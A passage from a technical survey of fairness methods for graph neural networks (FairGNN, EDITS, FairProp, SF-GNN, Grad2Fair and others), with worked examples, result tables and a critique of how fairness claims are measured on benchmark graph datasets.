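An adversary can only learn from nodes whose group is known, and many people don't disclose theirs. FairGNN, by Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, deals with this by estimating the missing attributes. It has four parts:

- A graph neural network computes a vector for each node and predicts its label.
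- An estimator, a second graph neural network, predicts the sensitive attribute of nodes that have not disclosed it. This often works because of homophily.
- An adversary predicts the known or estimated attribute from the first network's vectors.
- A covariance term penalizes any link between the predicted labels and the attribute.

The full objective is

min over classifier and estimator, max over adversary: L_C + L_E + α |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| − β L_A

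L_C, L_E and L_A are the losses of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary, ŝ is the known or estimated attribute, and ŷ is the predicted probability of a positive label. (The paper gives L_A opposite signs in two formulas. Here a lower value means a better adversary.)

Dai and Wang prove that errors in the estimated attributes need not prevent statistical parity. The theorem has two assumptions:

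1. Among nodes of the same true group, the estimated attribute is independent of the vector.
2. A node that the estimator labels red is not exactly as likely to be red as one that it labels blue.

If the contest between classifier and adversary reaches its global optimum, the predictions then satisfy statistical parity. To see why, let u be the probability that a node labelled red is truly red, and v the same probability for a node labelled blue. At the optimum, the vectors have the same distribution in both estimated groups. By the first assumption, each of these distributions is a mixture of the true groups' distributions, p_red and p_blue:

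u p_red + (1 − u) p_blue = v p_red + (1 − v) p_blue

Rearranging gives (u − v)(p_red − p_blue) = 0. Since u and v differ, the true groups must have the same distribution.

By the same algebra, when training does not reach the optimum, the distance T between the true groups is the distance between the estimated groups divided by |u − v|. If u is 0.8 and v is 0.3, a remaining distance of 0.05 between the estimated groups means a distance of 0.1 between the true ones.

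The first assumption is doubtful in a graph. Dai and Wang justify it by noting that the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both use the same links and features. The estimator is likely to label a red node with mostly blue neighbours as blue, and the node's vector is likely to resemble those of blue nodes for the same reason. The global optimum also requires the best possible adversary, but the experiments used a linear one.

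FairGNN's covariance term is meant to compensate for unstable adversarial training. Luo and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no predictions, ΔSP equals the absolute covariance divided by the variance of the attribute, so zero covariance means exact parity. But FairGNN applies the term to probabilities, where zero covariance ensures only that both groups have the same average probability. For example, if four red nodes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and four blue nodes have 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, both groups average 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, three red nodes and one blue node get a positive prediction, so ΔSP is 0.5.

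Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on two samples of the social network Pokec, with about 67,000 users each, and on a Twitter network of 403 NBA players. On Pokec, the task was to predict a user's field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. On the NBA network, it was to predict whether a player's salary was above the median, with nationality (US or overseas) as the sensitive attribute. The models were given the sensitive attribute for only 200 users in each Pokec sample and 50 players. The gaps below are in percentage points.

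| Network | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairGNN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | ΔEO, GCN | ΔEO, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.2% | 70.0% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 70.5% | 70.1% | 9.6 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| NBA | 71.2% | 71.1% | 7.9 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

FairGNN removed most of both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee the low ΔEO, which is an experimental result. The NBA figures are less certain than they look, because a single overseas player in the test set changes that group's rate by about two percentage points.

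Bose and Hamilton's method had larger ΔSP gaps in the same comparison, from 2.9 to 4.1 points, and an accuracy of about 65% to 66%. It was at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the nodes' features.

Further tests on Pokec-z support the use of an estimator. With the estimator, ΔSP was about as low for 200 known attributes as for 3,000, while a version without it needed many more known attributes to become effective. A weaker estimator that ignored the links, with an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.80, made the predictions only slightly less fair. Removing either the adversary or the covariance term increased ΔSP considerably, but it stayed well below that of an ordinary graph network.

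### Instability and later tests

Balunović and colleagues tested the stability of adversarial training on an artificial problem that has a perfect solution. The two groups' data are mirror images, so reversing the signs of one group's data makes the two sets identical while preserving the label. In 100 runs with different random starting points, adversarial training rarely found vectors that hid the group.

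When Dai and Wang increased the adversary's weight, the statistical parity gap (ΔSP) first fell and then rose, and accuracy dropped quickly at high weights. They attribute the rise in ΔSP to the difficulty of finding the optimum when the adversary dominates.

Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, retested FairGNN's approach on NBA and Pokec data. With a GCN, it kept group gaps small without losing accuracy, as in the original experiments. Other graph networks were more sensitive to the adversary and lost some accuracy or fairness. By contrast, Dai and Wang found that a version based on the GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was slightly fairer than the GCN version. The two studies used different label sets and training splits, which may explain the difference.

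Surma and colleagues also checked whether hiding one attribute protects another. After adversarial training against region on Pokec or nationality on NBA, a classifier could recover gender or age about as well as before. Bose and Hamilton's filters revealed less about these other attributes, but accuracy fell significantly.

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) presents a method that still trains an adversary on the final vectors of a graph neural network. In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) criticize such training as unstable. They also object that methods for fair vectors, including Bose and Hamilton's, don't specify how that fairness carries over to a later task. The total variation bound describes how it carries over, but only in terms of T, which adversarial training never computes.

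## Fair node classification with graph neural networks

Adversarial training makes it hard to infer a node's group from the vector passed to a classifier. Other methods for graph neural networks aim more directly at equal rates of positive predictions across groups. They edit the data, penalize the gap between groups, or change how the network combines the features of neighbouring nodes.

### How averaging over neighbours affects the gap

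In each layer of a graph neural network, every node collects a message from each neighbour, combines the messages and updates its own vector. This is called message passing. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, write the new vector of a node v as

h(v) = φ( x(v), ⊕ ψ(x(u), x(v)) )

where ⊕ runs over the neighbours u of v. The function ψ computes a message, ⊕ is a sum, an average or a maximum, and φ combines the result with the node's own features x(v). Chen and colleagues trace unfairness in these networks to the links, the features and the aggregation itself.

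Aggregation on its own can make a node's group easier to predict from a feature, even as it narrows the gap between the group means. In the eight-node graph, suppose that a feature has mean 1 among red nodes and mean 0 among blue nodes, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. When each node's value is replaced by the plain average over itself and its four neighbours, a red node's average covers four red nodes and one blue node, so its mean is 0.8, while a blue node's mean is 0.2. The gap falls from 1 to 0.6, but averaging five independent noise terms divides the noise's standard deviation by √5, to 0.447. The ratio of gap to noise therefore rises from 1 to 0.6/0.447, or 1.34.

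Averaging can widen the disparity in predictions. If the noise is normally distributed and a classifier selects every node above 0.5, it selects 69% of red nodes and 31% of blue nodes before averaging, for a ΔSP of 0.38. After averaging, it selects 75% and 25%, for a ΔSP of 0.50.

A classifier trained on this one graph could separate the colours even better. The averages for r1 and r2 include the same four red nodes and differ only through b1 and b2, so differences within a colour shrink to a fifth of their former size, while the gap between the colours shrinks only to 0.6.

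The effect depends on the mix of neighbours. If a node has d neighbours and a fraction h of them belong to its own group, averaging multiplies the ratio of gap to noise by

|1 + d(2h − 1)| / √(d + 1)

With four neighbours, this factor is below 1 when h is between about 0.10 and 0.65, and averaging then makes a node's group harder to infer. If every node in the example had two neighbours of each colour, the factor would be 0.45, and ΔSP would fall from 0.38 to 0.18. With 24 neighbours, the range shrinks to between 0.38 and 0.58, so even mild homophily makes the group easier to infer. Extreme heterophily has the same effect. If all four neighbours had the other colour, the factor would again be 1.34, but red nodes would now have the lower averages.

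Averaging also reduces noise less when the noise is correlated between neighbours. If every pair of the five nodes had a noise correlation above 0.2, averaging would make a node's group harder to infer in the eight-node graph as well.

Experiments on real data show no consistent harm to fairness from using the links. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on standard fairness datasets. The average ΔSP was 8.6 percentage points for a GCN, which uses the links, and 8.5 for an ordinary neural network, which ignores them. Both figures varied by about ten points or more.

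### Editing links and masking features

EDITS, by Dong, Liu, Jalaian and Li (2022), changes the features and links before training. It compares the groups' feature distributions, both in the raw data and after several rounds of averaging over links. Its measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one group's values must move to reproduce the other group's distribution. In outline, EDITS looks for new features X̃ and links Ã that solve

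minimize W(red, blue) + μ₁ ‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂ ‖Ã − A‖²

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the other terms discourage large changes. Any network can then train on the edited graph.

The Wasserstein distance can be misleading because it is measured in the feature's own units. In the example above, averaging reduces the distance from 1 to 0.6 but makes a node's group easier to infer from the feature.

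FairVGNN uses the finding of Wang, Zhao and colleagues that mixing features over links can turn a harmless one into a proxy for the group (see the first section). It multiplies each node's features by a mask,

x̃(v) = m ⊙ x(v)

where an entry of 0 in m removes a feature for everyone. It also limits the weights that the network can give to suspect features. The method isn't free of adversarial training, because it learns the mask by trying to defeat an adversary. Removing a whole feature also removes anything it revealed about the label, and the links remain.

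Both methods had problems in later tests. Kariotakis and Konar tried them on Recidivism, a network of 6,172 criminal defendants with race as the sensitive attribute. ΔSP was 19.1 points with EDITS and 19.5 with FairVGNN, compared with 18.4 for a standard GNN with no correction. FairVGNN did better on Credit, where its ΔSP was 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the standard GNN. EDITS ran out of memory or took too long on Credit, which has 30,000 nodes, and on both Pokec samples.

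### Changing the message-passing step

FairSIN, by Yang, Liu, Yan and Shi (2024), adds information about the other group to each node before it passes messages:

x̃(v) = x(v) + δ × (average features of v's neighbours from other groups)

In the eight-node example, a red node's blue neighbour has mean 0 and a blue node's red neighbour has mean 1. The new means are therefore 1 for red and δ for blue, and the gap disappears at δ = 1. But a node such as r3 in the variant graph has no blue neighbour, so FairSIN trains a small network to estimate the missing average from the node's own features. Noisy features indicate a node's group imperfectly, so these estimates remove only part of the gap. In the tests by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, FairSIN had an average accuracy of 66.5% and a ΔSP of 8.5 points, almost the same as the ordinary GCN.

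FMP, by Jiang, Han and colleagues, builds fairness into the aggregation. Its starting point is APPNP, which first computes scores H₀ from each node's features and then spreads them along the links:

H ← (1 − γ) S H + γ H₀

The matrix S combines each node's scores with those of its neighbours, and γ brings back some of the original scores in each round, like the restarts in PageRank. These rounds gradually minimize a function f(H) that is small when linked nodes have similar scores and all scores stay near H₀. FMP adds the parity gap to this function:

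minimize f(H) + λ Σ₍classes₎ | average probability for red − average probability for blue |

FMP turns the steps of an optimization program into the layers of the network. Converting scores to probabilities makes the problem non-convex, so the layers are not guaranteed to approach the best solution. In Kariotakis and Konar's tests, with gender as the sensitive attribute on Pokec, FMP had a smaller gap between groups than APPNP on Pokec-n (1.7 points against 6.6) and Pokec-z (3.9 against 5.2). On Credit, both had a gap of 3.5 points, and on Recidivism, FMP's gap was slightly larger.

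### FairProp: equal averages after every step

FairProp also starts from APPNP but avoids the non-convex problem by constraining the scores directly. After every step along the links, it moves each node's vector:

h(v) ← h(v) + average of all nodes − average of v's group

This is the nearest set of vectors in which all groups have the same average. In the eight-node example with γ = 0.1, the first step gives red nodes a mean of 0.82 and blue nodes a mean of 0.18. The correction then lowers every red value by 0.32 and raises every blue value by the same amount. The correction has no trainable parameters, and ordinary gradient descent can train a network that includes it.

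FairProp alternates steps and projections, as FairRARI does for PageRank. Its convergence proof, unlike FairRARI's, covers all undirected graphs, provided the degrees used in S count each node as its own neighbour. S is then symmetric, and multiplying by it never increases the distance between two sets of vectors. Each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.1 and the ten steps that Kariotakis and Konar use, up to 35% of the initial error can remain, although the group averages are equal after every step.

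Projecting only once, at the end, would also equalize the averages, but Kariotakis and Konar object that this shifts all members of a group by the same amount and moves a minority much further than the majority. Projecting at every step moves nodes deep inside their group more than nodes with many links to the other group.

FairProp doesn't always divide the burden more evenly than a single projection at the end. In the variant graph, after enough steps with γ = 0.1, FairProp moves r3 and r4 by 85% of the original gap, r1 and r2 by 63%, and the blue nodes by only 26%. A single projection at the end would move every node by 50%.

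What equal averages guarantee depends on the task. If the output is a linear score, such as a predicted percentage, the groups' average predictions over the whole graph are exactly equal. For classification, Kariotakis and Konar bound the difference between the groups' average probabilities. With two groups, two classes and equal group averages, the bound is

0.71 × the larger group's spread

where the spread is the square root of the total variance of a group's final scores. A spread of 1 allows a difference of 71 points. The bound also doesn't cover ΔSP, which can be large even when the averages are equal, as in the variant graph.

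The evidence for a low ΔSP is therefore experimental:

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP | ΔSP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (age) | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism (race) | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z (gender) | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n (gender) | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |

None of 14 other fair methods had a lower ΔSP than FairProp on any of these datasets, though one tied on Credit. FairGAT, which reduces the weight of links that contribute to disparity, was more accurate on both Pokec samples, with ΔSP values of 2.0 and 2.3. Kariotakis and Konar report no ΔEO for FairProp, and the method does not control it.

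Users can loosen the constraint by allowing a small difference between the averages. They can also tighten the bound by adding a penalty on the spread within each group. But in link prediction, a penalty strong enough to remove the gap entirely destroyed accuracy, because it pulled all nodes toward the same point.

### Removing the slow pattern from diffusion

Message passing resembles heat flowing through a graph, and differences between nodes fade at different speeds. In the eight-node graph, the difference between the colours fades most slowly. With the normalized Laplacian, it has eigenvalue 1/2, and each step of the diffusion

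x ← x − Lx

cuts it in half. The patterns that separate whole red-blue pairs have eigenvalue 1 and vanish in one step.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues make the group difference decay faster. Their simplest method replaces L with L + γzzᵀ, where z is a unit vector with one positive value for all red nodes and one negative value for all blue nodes. In the example, this raises the eigenvalue of the colour pattern by γ, so γ = 1/2 removes the pattern in one step. A γ above 3/2 would make the pattern grow with each step. Two other versions target the slowly fading patterns that correlate with the group.

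The difference between the groups' average scores provably tends to zero as diffusion continues. As with FairProp, this result applies to continuous scores, not to the final yes-or-no predictions. The best version of the method had an average accuracy of 70.2% and a ΔSP of 6.0 points. Reweighting, a 2009 method that changes how much each training record counts and does not use the links, had an accuracy of 70.3% and a ΔSP of 5.2 points. Before adopting a fair graph network, it makes sense to check whether the links improve the predictions at all.

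### A parity penalty and subgraph filtering

A penalty on the parity gap leaves the network as it is and changes only the training objective:

L = L_label + λ | average p̂ for red − average p̂ for blue |

L_label is the usual loss for wrong labels, and p̂ is the predicted probability of a positive label. As with FairGNN's covariance term, equal average probabilities don't ensure equal rates of positive predictions.

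Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, combine this penalty with a filter on the links. Their method, SF-GNN, flags a link if both nodes belong to the same group and at least one of two further conditions holds:

- One of the nodes is a hub, meaning that its degree is above a chosen quantile.
- The two nodes have a neighbour in common.

During message passing, a flagged link has weight 0 with probability p and weight γ otherwise. All other links keep weight 1. The penalty grows from zero to its full strength over the first 100 rounds of training.

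In the eight-node graph, all 12 same-colour links belong to triangles, so SF-GNN flags them but not the four mixed links. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the average weight of a same-colour link is 0.64. Using this as a fixed weight in the average from the start of this section gives a gap between the colours of 0.49 and noise of 0.46. The gap-to-noise ratio, which measures how easily the group can be inferred, is then 1.07 times that of the raw feature, compared with 1.34 times without the filter.

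Lu and colleagues use quantiles between 0.4 and 0.6 to define hubs, so about half the nodes count as hubs. Because these nodes have the most links, the filter probably covers most same-group links, although Lu and colleagues present it as selective.

The table compares SF-GNN with other methods on five datasets. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, and ΔSP and ΔEO in percentage points. The sensitive attribute is nationality for NBA, gender for German, age for Credit, race for Income and region for Pokec-n.

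| Dataset | GCN | FairSIN | FMP | SF-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5 / 9.5 / 13.9 | 64.8 / 11.1 / 9.1 | 66.3 / 7.7 / 9.6 | 72.2 / 2.3 / 9.1 |
| German | 65.1 / 6.5 / 4.2 | 63.0 / 7.4 / 10.3 | 62.5 / 6.6 / 10.4 | 70.6 / 3.1 / 6.4 |
| Credit | 66.0 / 3.5 / 6.4 | 67.8 / 0.8 / 1.7 | 71.8 / 1.2 / 2.3 | 72.5 / 1.5 / 2.8 |
| Income | 63.8 / 14.7 / 13.0 | 59.2 / 6.6 / 4.8 | 72.4 / 3.5 / 5.1 | 74.6 / 3.4 / 3.1 |
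| Pokec-n | 84.9 / 1.6 / 2.8 | 85.3 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 87.1 / 2.8 / 2.6 | 91.3 / 1.1 / 3.3 |

SF-GNN was more accurate than the other three methods on every dataset and had the lowest ΔSP on all but Credit. Its ΔEO was higher than the ordinary GCN's on German and Pokec-n, which is possible because the objective does not use true labels.

Lu and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The next table gives ΔSP and ΔEO for each version.

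| Dataset | Penalty and filter | Penalty only | Filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.3 / 9.1 | 9.2 / 19.4 | 6.5 / 14.0 |
| German | 3.1 / 6.4 | 1.7 / 4.6 | 4.5 / 2.6 |
| Credit | 1.5 / 2.8 | 1.1 / 1.7 | 8.9 / 17.4 |
| Income | 3.4 / 3.1 | 2.9 / 4.2 | 21.8 / 11.8 |
| Pokec-n | 1.1 / 3.3 | 1.4 / 4.9 | 0.6 / 1.3 |

On Credit and Income, the penalty accounted for almost all of the reduction in the gap, and the filter alone left a large gap. Adding the filter to the penalty raised ΔSP slightly on German, Credit and Income. It clearly helped only on NBA, where results varied a lot between runs. These results give good reason to use the plain penalty, which is much simpler, and little reason to use the filter.

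### Grad2Fair: working without the sensitive attribute

A company may have no record of anyone's group because of privacy law or users' reluctance to disclose it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, try to improve fairness without such records and without guessing the groups. For each node that a network misclassifies, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's features, which measures how strongly a small change in the features would change the loss. On the German data, the distributions of these gradients for women and men barely overlapped.

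Grad2Fair has two stages:

1. Train a network normally for 50 or 100 rounds, then continue with only the half of the training nodes that it classifies most confidently. This is meant to exaggerate its bias by making it rely on easy patterns that fit the majority.
2. Find the nodes that this network gets wrong, and train a new network that gives them more weight.

The weight of a misclassified node u in the second stage is

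w(u) = 1 + λ k(u)

where k(u) is the size of its gradient, rescaled so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. All other nodes have weight 1. If three misclassified nodes have gradients of size 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and λ is 10, their weights are 1, 6 and 11.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the first stage widens the difference in average loss between nodes that fit the dominant pattern and nodes that don't, and that the second stage narrows it. The proof assumes that each training step helps the favoured nodes more than the others, which is close to its conclusion. It also doesn't cover ΔSP, which can be large even when a classifier makes no errors in either group. The perfect classifier in the first section, for example, has a ΔSP of 0.5.

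The table compares ordinary training with Grad2Fair. The sensitive attribute is age for Credit and region for Pokec.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Grad2Fair | ΔSP, ordinary | ΔSP, Grad2Fair | ΔEO, ordinary | ΔEO, Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GCN | 73.8% | 75.0% | 11.9 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Credit, GIN | 74.6% | 74.8% | 11.3 | 4.9 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6% | 67.2% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
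| Pokec-z, GIN | 68.3% | 66.7% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

ΔSP and ΔEO both fell in every row, but on Credit with the GCN, ΔSP varied between runs by 4.6 points, which is about as large as its average. On Bail, a network of defendants with race as the sensitive attribute, Grad2Fair with a GCN had a ΔSP of 4.4, a ΔEO of 2.2 and an accuracy of 84.0%. FairGKD, an earlier method that also works without the sensitive attribute, had larger gaps (5.5 and 3.7) but higher accuracy (87.3%).

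The first stage is of doubtful value. Removing it improved fairness in most cases, and Zhu and colleagues left it out for the Credit and Pokec-n results above. It also seems to fail with a GIN on Bail, where the F1 score (an accuracy measure that focuses on positive labels) dropped sharply.

Grad2Fair can't distinguish the groups if their gradients don't differ. On Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely after ordinary training. With a GCN, the first stage widened the difference between their averages only from 0.000024 to 0.000029. In such cases, Grad2Fair gives more weight to hard examples, whether or not they belong to the disadvantaged group.

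### Who has to disclose their group

The methods differ in whose group they require and when.

| Method | In training | At prediction |
|---|---|---|
| EDITS | yes | only to edit the links and features of new nodes |
| FairVGNN | yes | no |
| Parity penalty | yes, for the training nodes | no |
| FairSIN | yes | no |
| FMP, FairProp, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | yes, for every node | yes, for every node |
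| SF-GNN | yes, for every node whose links it filters | no |
| Grad2Fair | no | no |

Using the group at prediction means treating people differently because of it. If two people have the same vector after a step of FairProp but belong to different groups, the projection gives them different vectors, and one may get a loan that the other does not. A company that isn't allowed to use the attribute in individual decisions can't use such a method, however small its ΔSP is.

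SF-GNN avoids this, but without a new node's group, the filter can't recognize the node's same-group links, so they enter at full weight, unlike in training. Even a company that uses Grad2Fair must learn some people's groups to check whether ΔSP fell or to choose λ by its effect on fairness.

### When everyone gets the same prediction

A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has a ΔSP and a ΔEO of 0, and its accuracy can still be fairly high if one label is common. In the German data, 700 of the 1,000 clients are good credit risks, so approving everyone gives an accuracy of 70%. SF-GNN's accuracy there was 70.6%, the highest in its comparison. In Credit, about 78% of clients did not default, so predicting that nobody defaults gives an accuracy of about 78%. FairSAD, which isolates the sensitive attribute in a separate part of each vector, tied with FairProp for the lowest ΔSP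 on Credit in Kariotakis and Konar's tests, but its accuracy was only 78.1%. Both accuracies are so close to those of a constant prediction that they don't show the classifiers learned much, although they don't prove that the classifiers ignored their input.

Papers rarely report how many people get a positive prediction. It is possible to work this out from the accuracy and the F1 score, because

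(1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) = base rate + selection rate

Judging by the scores in Zhu and colleagues' tests on Credit, where not defaulting is the positive label, the GCN gave about 69% of clients a positive prediction without Grad2Fair and about 80% with it. Part of the fall in ΔSP from 11.9 to 4.7 may therefore come from approving more people of every age. With the GIN, the share rose only from about 70% to 72%, while ΔSP fell by about as much as it did with the GCN. This is better evidence that Grad2Fair reduced the disparity itself.

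## Testing a fairness claim on graph data

A paper on a fair graph model usually reports a lower ΔSP than that of competing methods. The low figure can have causes unrelated to fairness, such as a small test set or a model that gives everyone the same prediction. Someone who has the data, the test predictions and the groups can check for these causes in five steps:

1. Find out what the nodes and links are, and compute the ΔSP of the true labels.
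2. Train a model that ignores the links on the same data.
3. Work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.
4. Compare methods at equal accuracy, and include a constant prediction.
5. Repeat the test for all relevant groups and on a changed graph.

### What the nodes and links are

Most papers on fair node classification use the same few datasets. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025), for example, compares nine models on German, Bail, Credit and two samples of Pokec.

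| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Sensitive attribute | Label | ΔSP of the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 bank clients | similar credit accounts | gender | credit risk | 7.5 |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card users | similar spending and payments | age | default | 5.6 |
| Bail (or Recidivism) | 18,876 defendants | similar criminal records and demographics | race | bail | 7.5 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users of a social network | friendships | region | field of work | 1.5 |
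| Pokec-z | 67,796 users of the same network | friendships | region | field of work | 6.6 |
| NBA | 403 basketball players | contacts on Twitter | nationality | salary above the median | about 3 |

Only Pokec and NBA are observed networks. German, Credit and Bail began as tables, and researchers added a link wherever two records were similar. A link in these three graphs doesn't mean that two people know each other, so tests on them can't establish how well a method works on real social ties.

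The last column gives the gap in the labels, in percentage points, which is also the gap a perfect classifier would have. It follows from group counts and correlations in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024), *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) and the paper by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. A GCN that Qian and colleagues trained on Bail had a ΔSP of 7.4, almost exactly the gap in the labels, so its ΔSP is not evidence that the model added any bias.

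Some newer datasets have a far larger gap. Qian and colleagues built one from the Twitter accounts of 3,508 athletes. The task is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, and race is the sensitive attribute. About 92% of the white athletes play baseball, compared with 7% of the Black athletes, so a perfect classifier has a ΔSP of 86 points. A method can reach parity on this dataset only by misclassifying many athletes, so equal opportunity is a more sensible test.

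The same name can also refer to different data. Credit has 200,526 links in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, 304,754 in Sasaki's and 1,421,858 in Qian and colleagues'. Even basic statistics can conflict. For a smaller version of Pokec-n with 6,185 users, Sasaki gives a homophily of 0.59 for region and 0.95 for field of work, while Pérez-Peralta and colleagues give almost exactly the reverse. Their figures are more plausible, because if 95% of links joined people in the same field, a GCN should predict the field much better than the 69% accuracy they report.

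### Does the model need the links?

Qian and colleagues compared a GCN and two fair methods, FairGNN and NIFTY, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses each node's features but not the links. NIFTY trains a network to give a node a similar vector when its sensitive attribute is switched. They tuned each model and averaged five runs with different random seeds. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and ΔSP in percentage points.

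| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

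On the three graphs made from tables, the links did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Qian and colleagues also conclude that the MLP is clearly fairer on these graphs, but their figures support this only for ΔSP on Bail. The MLP's ΔEO on Bail was 4.4, about the same as the GCN's 4.3.

On Credit, the averages and standard deviations fit only one pattern, in which four of the five MLP runs gave every client the same prediction. Four runs with a ΔSP of 0 and one with a ΔSP of 11.3 produce the reported average of 2.26 and standard deviation of 4.51. This pattern also gives the reported accuracy if those four runs were right 77.9% of the time, which is exactly the share of clients who did not default. The one run that distinguished between clients had about the same accuracy and ΔSP as the GCN.

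The German result has a similar weakness. By the formula at the end of the previous section, the GCN approved roughly 72% of clients, the MLP 92% and FairGNN 99%. Approving nearly everyone leaves little room for approval rates to differ between groups.

On Pokec and NBA, the GCN was three to five points more accurate than the MLP, so the links did help in that comparison, although Qian and colleagues describe all six graphs as short of useful information. A GCN may not beat a stronger model that ignores the links. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is designed for tabular data, on the smaller versions of Pokec. It was 1.6 points more accurate than their GCN on Pokec-n and 3.4 points more accurate on Pokec-z, with a smaller ΔSP on both. The baseline without links should therefore be the best available model for tabular data, not just an MLP.

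Dong and colleagues' benchmark covers more methods but doesn't include this check, since its baselines, DeepWalk and an ordinary graph neural network, both use the links. It compares ten fair methods on seven datasets. Two of the datasets are new co-author networks, with 39,424 and 129,726 people and continent as the sensitive attribute. No method was best on every measure. FairVGNN, for example, predicted best on Credit and both Pokec samples but ran out of memory on the co-author networks, and EDITS ran out of memory on the four largest graphs.

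### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose a test set contains 100 red and 100 blue nodes, and a model selects each node with probability 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the two selection rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07

ΔSP is an absolute difference, so chance makes it positive even for a model that treats both groups alike. Such a model would have an average ΔSP of 5.6 points in this test. Reducing the standard error to one point would require 5,000 test nodes per group. ΔEO is even noisier because it uses only nodes with positive labels. If half the labels are positive, its standard error here is 10 points.

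In the eight-node graph, a coin toss for each node is as fair as a procedure can be, but its average ΔSP is 0.27.

The next table shows the same calculation for the real datasets, assuming that a quarter of the people with a known label and group are in the test set and that the model selects half of them. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Test nodes in each group | Standard error | Average ΔSP under equal treatment |
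|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 27 and 74 | 11 | 9 |
| German | 78 and 172 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Pokec-n | 477 and 1,098 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Credit | 671 and 6,829 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Bail | 2,329 and 2,390 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

By Sasaki's counts, only about 6,300 of Pokec-n's 66,569 users have both a known region and a usable label. The calculation also treats nodes as independent. In a graph neural network, neighbours share information, so their predictions tend to agree and the true error can be larger than the calculated one. Two methods tested on the same people share some of this error, so the difference between their results can be more precise than either result.

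Training adds more variation because a network starts from random weights. When Qian and colleagues trained models on the German dataset with five seeds, the standard deviation of ΔSP was 11.6 points for the GCN, 6.4 for the MLP and 3.2 for FairGNN. FairGNN's standard deviation was nearly twice its average gap of 1.8 points.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' results on NBA vary even more. They report each model's ΔSP from a final test on 101 players, and a standard deviation from five cross-validation folds, which differ in their data as well as in the random start. FairGNN's gap was 1.1 with a standard deviation of 7.2, and FairDrop's was 1.7 with a standard deviation of 7.3. The standard deviation exceeded the gap for 20 of the 28 models, so the table can't establish which of them is fairest. (In the paper's summary table, the figures after the ± sign measure differences between the five datasets,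 not noise.)

Published standard deviations need checking too. Dong and colleagues report a ΔSP of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 1.89 for Fairwalk on Pokec-z, from three runs. That standard deviation is impossible if they averaged ΔSP, because three non-negative numbers with a mean of 0.60 have a standard deviation of at most 1.04. They may have averaged the signed gaps instead, in which case a bias against one region in one run would cancel a bias against the other region in another run.

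Results for the same method also vary between research teams by more than the improvements that papers claim. Dai and Wang's original paper reported a ΔSP of 0.8 points for FairGNN on Pokec-n, while Qian and colleagues measured 5.8 and Dong and colleagues measured 8.1.

### Comparing methods at equal accuracy

Anyone can lower the ΔSP of a model without making it any smarter. It is enough to pick some people at random and give them all the same prediction. If the model decides for a share s of people and the others get the constant prediction, then on average

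gap = s × the model's gap
accuracy = s × the model's accuracy + (1 − s) × the constant's accuracy

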